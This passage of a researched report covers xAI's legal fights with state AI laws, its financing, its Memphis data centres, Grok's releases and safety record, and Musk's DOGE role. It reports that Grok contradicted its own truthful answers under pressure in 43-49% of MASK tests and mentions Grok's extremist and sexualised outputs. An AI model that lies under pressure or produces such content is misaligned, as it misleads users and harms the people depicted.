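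xAI sued on 9 April. It described the law as an effort to embed the state's "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), and said it had built Grok to answer from evidence and reason regardless of political correctness. This matches Musk's complaints about ChatGPT in 2023.

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A December 2025 executive order had directed the attorney general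 to challenge state AI laws, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado under which xAI would wait to ask for a full injunction until the state had written its final rules. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It drops the separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing anti-discrimination law instead, according to DLA Piper (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that represents xAI in the California case.

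xAI got much of what it wanted from Colorado without a ruling that the old law was unconstitutional. How far the suit caused the repeal is unclear, as Colorado's politicians had been trying to rewrite the law since the year before.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and whether there is a consistent line

Two newer state laws are the closest successors to SB 1047. California's SB 53, also by Wiener, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audit, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties starting in 2027. Neither Musk nor xAI is known to have taken a public position on either law or to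 have challenged one.

xAI does appear to be complying with SB 53. The law calls the document it requires a "frontier AI framework", and xAI published one under that title on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. Confusingly, xAI cited the same document in court as its limited disclosure about training data.

| Rule | Subject | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophic harm | Musk supported it | Vetoed in 2024 |
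| EU code, safety chapter | Systemic risk | xAI signed | Voluntary, under a binding act |
| EU code, other two chapters | Transparency and copyright | xAI declined | Voluntary, under a binding act |
| AB 2013, California | Training data | xAI sued | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Discrimination | xAI sued | Replaced before taking effect |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk | No known position | In force since January 2026 |
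| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophic risk | No known position | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The simplest account is that Musk and xAI accept rules against catastrophe and fight rules about data, copyright and what a model may say. This fits every row of the table and Musk's reasons for wanting regulation. In the Washington Examiner's *Musk calls for AI regulations due to ‘potential danger to the public’* (2023), he said such dangers called for oversight, and AB 2013 and Colorado's law do little to prevent AI from killing anyone. His call for "insight" doesn't commit him to supporting AB 2013, because letting a referee see what companies are doing, as he wanted, is different from showing it to their competitors.

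A less flattering account fits the evidence nearly as well. Musk supported a bill that never took effect, and xAI signed a chapter that added little to its existing duties. When laws would have imposed new burdens, xAI went to court. SB 53 is the best test of the two accounts because it addresses catastrophic risk and already binds xAI. xAI seems to have complied without contesting it, which favours the first account. But SB 53 is easy to obey, and if xAI agreed with its purpose, it could have said so while the legislature was still deciding.

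xAI's free-speech argument against AB 2013 is harder to reconcile with support for safety laws. Courts judge laws that compel speech by standards of differing strictness, and xAI wants "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive. Bernal used an intermediate standard, and California wants a more lenient one. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with xAI in broad terms, companies could use the ruling against the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The same reasoning would have threatened SB 1047, which made developers publish their safety protocols and audit reports.

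Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that one could plausibly say the company wants no government disclosure requirements for AI. He also thought xAI would probably lose. Lawyers usually make every argument that might win, so xAI's free-speech claim doesn't prove that Musk wants to overturn safety laws. But xAI could have sued over its trade secrets alone, which would have protected its data with much less risk to the kind of law Musk supported in 2024.

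## How xAI has built and released its models, 2023–2026

When Musk announced xAI in July 2023, it had a dozen staff and no product. In the third quarter of 2026, its parent company, SpaceX, spent $16.4 billion on AI capital expenditures, or nearly $180 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). xAI's safety spending is harder to measure, but almost all the evidence suggests that it grew far more slowly.

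### The money and the Memphis data centre

In 2018 Musk told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and xAI later raised money on that scale. The company announced $6 billion from investors in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley said xAI had also raised $5 billion in equity and $5 billion in debt, and in January 2026 xAI announced a further $20 billion. These sums total $42 billion, more than a thousand times what Musk gave OpenAI.

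xAI spent much of the money on chips. In 2024 it turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus, which started with 100,000 Nvidia chips. By October xAI was already doubling that number. Nvidia said that month that the work had taken 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Data centres of this size usually take years. Nvidia had an interest in praising a customer, but the claim is believable because xAI announced the site in June and had the cluster running by September.

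The local grid could not supply enough electricity that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP in the dispute, said aerial photographs showed 35 of them. xAI had applied for permits for 15. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had heavy industry. xAI and local officials said that turbines on a site for less than a year needed no permit. The county granted a permit for 15 in July 2025. In January 2026, according to The Guardian, the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in revised rules that such turbines need air permits even when they are portable or temporary.

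This dispute was about air pollution, not AI escaping control, but it shows how much xAI valued speed. The company relied on an exemption that its opponents were already contesting, when it could have waited for grid power or for its permits.

xAI then built a second site, Colossus II. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* says that the two data centres straddle Tennessee and Mississippi and have more than one gigawatt of computing power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* calculates that AI took $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion SpaceX invested in the first quarter of 2026. The $16.4 billion of the third quarter was more than the AI business had spent in the whole of 2025.

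xAI may have built cheaply as well as quickly. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the first two clusters at Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's benchmark. It concludes that rent from one customer would repay SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month. That can't be right if the infrastructure includes the chips. A megawatt runs roughly 700 H100s, which at about $30,000 each would cost some $20 million. The low figure probably covers only the buildings, power and cooling.

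### The merger, the listing and Cursor

By early 2026 xAI was spending more than private investors could comfortably keep supplying. SpaceX bought it in February, which gave xAI access to the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. Starlink's operating profit in 2025 was $4.4 billion, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*, a summary of the prospectus. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* puts the AI segment's operating loss at almost $2.5 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, Starlink's 2025 profit would cover less than six months of AI losses, before any spending on new data centres.

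SpaceX therefore took a $20 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan to be repaid from longer-term funding) and sold shares to the public. It scheduled its listing for 12 June 2026 and reportedly hoped to raise up to $75 billion. Going public gave xAI a new source of money and, for the first time, required it to disclose its spending regularly.

In April SpaceX had also signed an option to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding program, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. That was more than the total xAI had announced raising as a separate company. SpaceX had completed the purchase by late August, when Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, described Musk's first meeting with Cursor's staff. At the meeting, Musk argued for building powerful AI before others did.

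### Renting chips to a rival

SpaceX also sells computing power to competing laboratories. In May 2026 it announced a deal for Anthropic to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months, for a total of nearly $45 billion. The Deep Dive says Anthropic gets full access to the original Colossus in Memphis, the data centre that xAI had built in 122 days to catch up with companies like Anthropic.

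Renting out computing capacity has changed the business. SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the rise to computing leases, Cursor and Grok, and also mentions a reported deal with Google. If Anthropic paid the full contract price, it supplied about half of the AI unit's revenue. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter, more than the American government did. Anthropic can leave the contract from 2027.

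SpaceX more than doubled its quarterly AI investment between the start of the year and the autumn, so the deal was hardly a retreat, even though chips that train Anthropic's Claude can't train Grok. Leasing also doesn't slow AI as a whole, because it lets one of the strongest laboratories train and run larger models than it otherwise could, and the income helps SpaceX buy more chips. The deal fits Musk's fear of a monopoly better than his fear of the technology itself.

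### How fast Grok has advanced

xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, four months after the company's launch. Grok-1.5 followed in March 2024, Grok-2 in August, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, so users got a new version every four to six months. When Grok 4 came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among all the models it had measured. xAI had taken two years to get there from nothing.

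xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.5 in the summer of 2026, but by then other companies had taken the lead. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter that also covers Grok 4.5, reports that the models American officials held back that summer because of their hacking abilities came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hendrycks has advised xAI, so the newsletter is not a hostile source.

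xAI still counted as a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, chose its companies partly from a leaderboard of 11 April. It explained that it was keeping the Chinese company DeepSeek even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, and made no such excuse for xAI. Some outsiders have nevertheless asked whether renting out so much capacity means that xAI will drop out of the race.

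### A late safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published an eight-page draft on 10 February, during the Paris summit. It said the draft applied to models it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months.

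The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that xAI had not released a new version by that date, 10 May. xAI adopted a framework on 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline and six weeks after releasing Grok 4.

The framework sets two numerical limits. For misuse, Grok should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help making biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, it should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. In that test, researchers first ask a model what is true without pressuring it. They then give it a reason to answer differently, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation, and count how often it contradicts its first answer.

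Testing for honesty makes sense, but a 50% limit on the dishonesty rate is very lax, especially for a company whose founder had said that a truth-seeking AI would be safe. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so the newer model met the standard despite being less honest.

The limit on dangerous answers is stricter, but it measures whether Grok refuses dangerous requests, not whether it could fulfil them. A model capable of designing a weapon would pass if it usually refused to, and users often find ways around refusals. The Future of Life Institute also found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's limits to a release decision, which it said made the limits "effectively non-binding".

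xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish with a major model. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Both worked for competitors, and their own companies had sometimes published late. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. A report appeared on 20 August, with the framework, so xAI had probably done at least some of the work. But for six weeks nobody outside could check it, while the public was using the model.

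xAI has done better since then. It published a report with Grok 4.1 and a longer framework in December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 made one compulsory. By May 2026 it had also expanded an agreement that lets the American government test its models before release.

### Who worked on safety

In January 2026, The Washington Post reported that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety. That month, CNN named three safety staff who had recently left: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who had led safety work on the model's later training; and Alex Chen, who had led work on its behaviour. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, had left in August 2025, saying he would start an investment firm to support AI safety research.

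Musk has not disputed that the team was small. In February 2026 he wrote on X that safety was everybody's job at the company, not the task of a separate department. Many engineers would agree that safety shouldn't belong to one team, but telling every employee to care about it doesn't assign anyone to run the necessary tests for biological weapons and deception, or give anyone the authority needed to delay a release when the results are bad.

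Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and later held a leadership position, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, three days before the planned listing. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present to its leaders on AI safety. He says he had warned that xAI was almost certain to break the law because it neglected safety. Neither company immediately commented.

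Kim mainly blames his supervisor at xAI, co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected proper safety testing, and Ba disregarded his instructions. If so, Musk did not want the neglect, but it would still reflect on him because he controlled the company and could have checked whether anyone was following his instructions. No court has ruled on these allegations. Kim is seeking damages and is now president of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

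### What went wrong with Grok

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to answer unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that the country's white farmers are the targets of organised killings. The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, but did not name the person. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions given to a chatbot before every conversation, and adding a few sentences to it can alter all of the chatbot's answers without retraining. Journalists noted that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims about the country, but nobody has produced evidence that he ordered the change.

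xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor its answers round the clock. It had had a similar problem in February, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin blamed that change on an employee who had acted without asking.

The new controls did not prevent a worse failure on 8 July, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology four days later, xAI blamed new instructions, which had been active for 16 hours, rather than the underlying model. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

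A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. The company released Grok 4 the day after the posts.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it makes the failure look more avoidable. The company did not describe July's change as unauthorised. It had promised in May that someone would review such changes, and either nobody did or the reviewer failed to try the new instructions on a few hostile posts.

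In the third failure, the product worked as xAI had designed it. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Many used it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group is an opponent of Musk, whose company X sued it in 2023. It extrapolated its estimate from a sample of 20,000 images, but the failure would be serious even if the true number were a tenth as large.

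Musk first responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image-making on the site to paying users, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

Governments reacted much more strongly than they had in 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission, Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. WIRED reported that at least 37 American attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it protect women and children.

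None of these failures came close to the catastrophe Musk fears, and they are limited evidence of how xAI would handle a dangerous system. Some reflect Musk's choice to have a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and a company could allow offensive jokes while being strict about biological weapons. But preventing either kind of harm takes the same habit of asking before release how people might misuse a product, and xAI needed no special expertise to foresee how users would misuse a button that altered photographs of strangers.

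### How xAI compares with its rivals

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

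| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **F (0.65)** |

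xAI came seventh of nine companies, down from fourth in the previous edition, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. The institute listed no progress by xAI and found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". It also said that xAI had published no tests of whether its models could do AI research themselves. This matters because such a model could speed up its own development.

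Some of the fall may come from changes in the index. The new edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, and xAI had just had one of the worst. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey. The graders relied on what companies disclose, so they could have given xAI no credit for work it did but never described. But the incidents had a limited effect on the overall score, because each area counts for a sixth of the total. If xAI had earned a C for current harms, as OpenAI and Google did, its overall score would have risen by at most a third of a point, to just under 1, which is a D and less than half of Google's score.

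Some of the graders, and the institute itself, had ties or positions that could have biased the grades for or against xAI. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which has campaigned publicly about xAI's safety record, and Stuart Russell was Musk's expert witness against OpenAI. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and once depended on Musk's money. But the gap between xAI and the three leaders is too large for one or two harsh graders to explain.

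The leaders' grades are poor too. The index gives no company better than a D+ for existential safety, the area closest to Musk's warnings, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Musk founded xAI on the claim that it would be safer than its competitors. On this evidence it is less safe in every area, though he could fairly say that none of them has a convincing plan.

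### Investors and the New York City Council ask questions

In May 2026, as SpaceX prepared to go public, two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, wrote an open letter to prospective investors in SpaceX. Their new nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, signed it, as did several other groups, including Encode. According to WIRED, they argued that xAI's safety record exposed SpaceX to lawsuits and regulation that its share price might not reflect. Hedley said xAI had the worst practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board".

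The letter asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, which the deal with Anthropic had made unclear. If so, the signatories wanted a public plan for safety and governance. They acknowledged the recent improvements and said the company's record did not rule out doing better in the future. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED.

In mid-September, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked five AI companies to testify under oath on 5 October about safety and a set of proposed AI laws. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic at first declined, and they and OpenAI accepted only after Menin had authorised subpoenas. Musk's company did not reply, so she subpoenaed it on 28 September. This was the first time she had used that power, according to Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has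 subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*.

SpaceX missed the New York City Council's hearing on AI safety. Its rivals had also been reluctant to appear, but they all attended. SpaceX agreed to appear on 16 October after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and it did not answer CNBC's request for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026).

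SpaceX sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager in its government affairs department, to the New York City Council hearing. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Kim also testified, saying that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. That matches The Washington Post's figure for a few months later. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she had not known of Kim's dismissal or his allegations, although he had sued the company four months earlier and Reuters had reported the lawsuit.

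Menin told the hearing that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible under the "strict controls" the company said it had. Castillo Madrid, the company's witness, offered no explanation but said the safety team could look into that instance, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). X had announced nine months earlier that it would block this kind of image. Menin's single demonstration doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is in a legal dispute with the company, also testified that Grok had made explicit images of her without her consent.

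Menin called the company's testimony "simply unacceptable". SpaceX had chosen to send a government affairs manager, who may have been the wrong person to ask about engineering. Under one of Menin's own bills, a third party would have to validate an AI system before any company could sell it or put it to use in New York, and the system would need a shutdown switch. Musk had asked state governors for something similar in 2017.

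## Serving in the Trump administration and working with it afterwards

Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, five weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Musk had endorsed him in July and spent more than $290 million supporting him and other Republicans in that year's elections (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*), compared with the $10 million he had pledged for AI safety research in 2015.

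Musk spent money to elect Trump, who had promised to repeal the main federal policy on AI safety. He gave other reasons for backing Trump, including immigration, free speech and government spending, and few donors agree with a candidate on everything. His spending shows how much those causes mattered to him, but it doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about AI.

### What safety advocates hoped for

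Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had distributed Musk's $10 million, was cautiously hopeful. He told Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that it would "make a big difference" whether Trump listened to Musk on AI or to the Republicans who opposed regulation. He was hopeful mainly because Musk had supported SB 1047 when Altman and Google had not. Tegmark wanted national safety standards, which he thought were the only way to stop American companies racing each other. He called a race with China to build AGI a "suicide race".

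Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, started a petition asking Trump to make Musk a special adviser on AI. The group argued that Musk had built AI and warned about its catastrophic risks, and that he had recently called for regulators to have insight into what the big companies were doing. According to Fox Business' *Petition calls for Trump admin to appoint Musk as AI adviser*, the group also wanted "proper mechanisms" for handling his conflicts of interest.

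The Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) predicted two days after the election that Trump would "radically scale back" federal work on good practice for the AI industry and concentrate on competing with China. Chloe Autio, an AI policy consultant, asked in Fortune (2024) how things would work out with so many voices and "so many powerful men with egos" around Trump. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) pointed out that Musk's fear of a catastrophe conflicted with his campaign against "woke" AI. For example, the Energy Department was then working with Anthropic to check that its Claude models would not help people build nuclear weapons. Musk had long warned about dangers on that scale, but preventing this one meant making a chatbot refuse some requests, and he and his allies on the right often denounced such refusals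 as censorship.

The optimists were right that Musk had said he feared AI and that he had Trump's attention, but their hopes also depended on him using his influence on AI. Around the inauguration in January 2025, Transformer reported no sign that he had done so. He appeared not to have posted about AI policy since the election. The White House's new AI policy adviser, Sriram Krishnan, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had fought SB 1047. The new head of its science office, Michael Kratsios, was close to Peter Thiel, another sceptic about AI safety.

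Musk knew some of these people well. Krishnan had helped him at Twitter, and David Sacks, whom Trump put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, had worked with him at PayPal. But there is no public evidence that Musk chose either of them for the AI posts.

Transformer thought Musk was more likely to have been distracted by other priorities than to have lacked influence. It argued that since he had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, he should have cared about this more than anything else. Private advice would not appear on X, so his public silence is weak evidence of what he told Trump. The appointments are harder to explain if he was pressing for safety and Trump was listening.

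### The post he held

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Despite its name, it was not a government department, which only Congress can create. *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), his order, renamed an existing White House technology office and set up a temporary organisation inside it, to close on 4 July 2026. In it, he told DOGE to modernise federal software and technology but gave it no role in AI policy. Agencies had to give DOGE access to all their unclassified records and computer systems as far as the law allowed, and each had to form a DOGE team of at least four people.

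DOGE became known for cutting jobs and contracts, and for its dealings with Musk. According to NBC News, the White House first publicly acknowledged on 3 February that he held a government post. He was a special government employee, a category for outsiders who work for the government for up to 130 days a year.

Several states sued over Musk's power. In response, White House official Joshua Fisher swore that Musk was a senior adviser to the president who could not make government decisions himself, and that he was neither DOGE's administrator nor one of its employees (Fisher, 2025, *Declaration of Joshua Fisher*). Within days, Trump said he had "put a man named Elon Musk in charge" (Botros and Ivanova, 2025, *Trump directly contradicts White House over who really runs DOGE*). The White House had a legal reason to play down Musk's authority, and Trump's description fits better with how DOGE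 operated. But even by Trump's account, Musk was in charge of cutting government, and other people were responsible for AI policy.

Musk thanked Trump on X on 28 May, and his formal departure began that night, according to Gulf Today's *Elon Musk leaves Trump administration after turbulent effort to slash government* (2025). OPB (2025) reported that he was to join Trump for a last Oval Office press conference on 30 May, the end of his 130 days.

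### How DOGE used AI

DOGE used AI in the cuts. It sped up the release of GSAi, a chatbot the General Services Administration had been developing for months, and gave it to about 1,500 federal workers for general tasks such as drafting emails. Fortune (2025), citing WIRED, reported that DOGE hoped to eventually use it to analyse contracts.

By then or soon after, DOGE was using a riskier tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care, wrote the program on his second day at DOGE. It sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to an AI model and asked whether the work was "munchable", meaning the department could drop it. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

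The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia admitted that the code made mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to act on its results unchecked. The department said its staff reviewed each contract several times before cancelling it, so the program's results may not have determined any of these cancellations.

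Musk's known part in this was small. Lavingia wrote that Musk agreed to let him publish the code, but there is no evidence that Musk had examined it. The episode does not contradict Musk's warnings, because he had said in 2018 that narrow AI was not a threat to the species. But an organisation he led began using an unreliable system for important decisions within days, much as xAI had released Grok's new features before testing them properly.

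### What the administration did about AI

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Musk's known part |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety | None |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners | Attacked its financing |
| 23 January | Trump orders a review of policies adopted under Biden's order | None |
| February | The press reports planned job cuts at the agency that houses the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models | Led the wider campaign of cuts |
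| 3 June | The Commerce Department renames the institute, dropping the word "safety" | None; he had left |

Biden's order had required companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share their safety test results. This was close to the "insight" Musk had asked for since 2017. Republicans called the order "dangerous" in their 2024 platform, as Fortune noted that November. They had drafted the platform before Musk endorsed Trump, so he did not cause the repeal. He could have asked Trump to keep the reporting rule, but there is no public sign that he did. Tegmark thought the loss would matter little because the order was "quite weak regulation", and Musk may have agreed.

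The AI Safety Institute, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, was even closer to what Musk had wanted because it resembled the outside observer he had described at Bletchley. In February 2025, safety advocates protested over reports that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, faced heavy job losses (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

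Musk has more responsibility here than for the repeal, because DOGE was driving job cuts across the government. But the administration was dismissing recent hires at many agencies, and there is no evidence that he singled out the institute or tried to protect it. The institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and still tests models.

Stargate is the only AI decision on which Musk's view is clear. Trump announced it at the White House with Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners said they would spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The next day Musk wrote on X, "They don't actually have the money," and said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, TechCentral reported.

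Trump's staff were reportedly furious with Musk (Nolan 2025, *Trump staffers are reportedly ‘furious’ with Elon Musk*). Trump himself was unbothered by Musk's criticism of the Stargate plan, explaining that Musk "hates one of the people in the deal". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) took this to mean Altman in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*.

Musk objected only that a rival couldn't pay for the $500 billion of new computing power, not that it would speed up a race he considered dangerous. Meanwhile, xAI was doubling the size of its own data centre in Memphis. His silence on the other decisions is more telling because he had been willing to contradict Trump in public on AI two days into the new administration, and had faced few consequences.

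### Government work for Grok

Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's companies had won an estimated $15.4 billion of government work over the previous decade. In early February, reporters asked Karoline Leavitt, Trump's press secretary, what would prevent conflicts of interest. She said that if Musk came across one in DOGE's work, "Elon will excuse himself", according to the Associated Press (2025). This left Musk to judge his own conflicts. Leavitt also said Musk had obeyed all applicable laws.

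In May, Reuters reported that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data (republished by InnovationAus as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*). Two of Reuters' unnamed sources said DOGE staff had also told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. If the department adopted Grok officially, it would have to pay xAI.

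Reuters could not find out which data DOGE had given Grok. Experts it consulted worried that xAI might train its models on confidential records, or gain information about federal contracts that its competitors could not get. Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed employees towards any particular product. The Defense Department said nobody had "directed" its DOGE team to use Grok or any other AI tool. Musk, xAI and the White House did not respond.

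Members of Congress described a related case in a letter released by Rep. Beyer's office. A DOGE staff member who also worked at SpaceX had reportedly built a Grok-2-based assistant for DOGE and hosted it on his personal website.

A federal criminal law bars officials, including temporary ones like Musk, from taking part in government matters that could benefit them financially. Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Reuters that Musk might have broken it if he was directly involved in the decisions to use Grok. If the staff acted on their own to please him, Painter thought that would be improper, but Musk would not have committed a crime. Nobody has publicly shown whether Musk was directly involved, and prosecutors rarely use the law.

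Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, responded to the report by urging the Defense Department to keep its AI contracts open to competition (Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*). On 14 July the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" six days earlier. In September the General Services Administration agreed to let any federal agency use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents, a token price like those xAI's competitors had already offered.

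xAI got the same maximum from the Pentagon as three established rivals, so the contract alone is weak evidence of favouritism. The timing says more about the Pentagon's standards than about Musk's influence, since a company that had just lost control of its chatbot's behaviour won defence work anyway. For Musk, the contracts gave xAI a direct interest in staying on good terms with the administration that made AI policy.

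### The Gulf data centres

Musk's clearest reported use of his position concerned a planned data centre in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners were negotiating to build the centre, which would be one of the world's largest, with G42, an AI company controlled by a brother of the United Arab Emirates' president. *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, by Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown in The Wall Street Journal, reported that Musk told G42 officials on a call that Trump would never approve the plan unless it included xAI. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

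Musk was still a senior adviser to the president that month. If the report is right, he told a foreign company that the president's approval depended on including his own company, xAI, which is a far more serious conflict of interest than anything known about the Pentagon contract. Trump backed the deal anyway, which is evidence that Musk's influence had limits. The Independent's *Musk tried to block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal* lists OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners, but not xAI.

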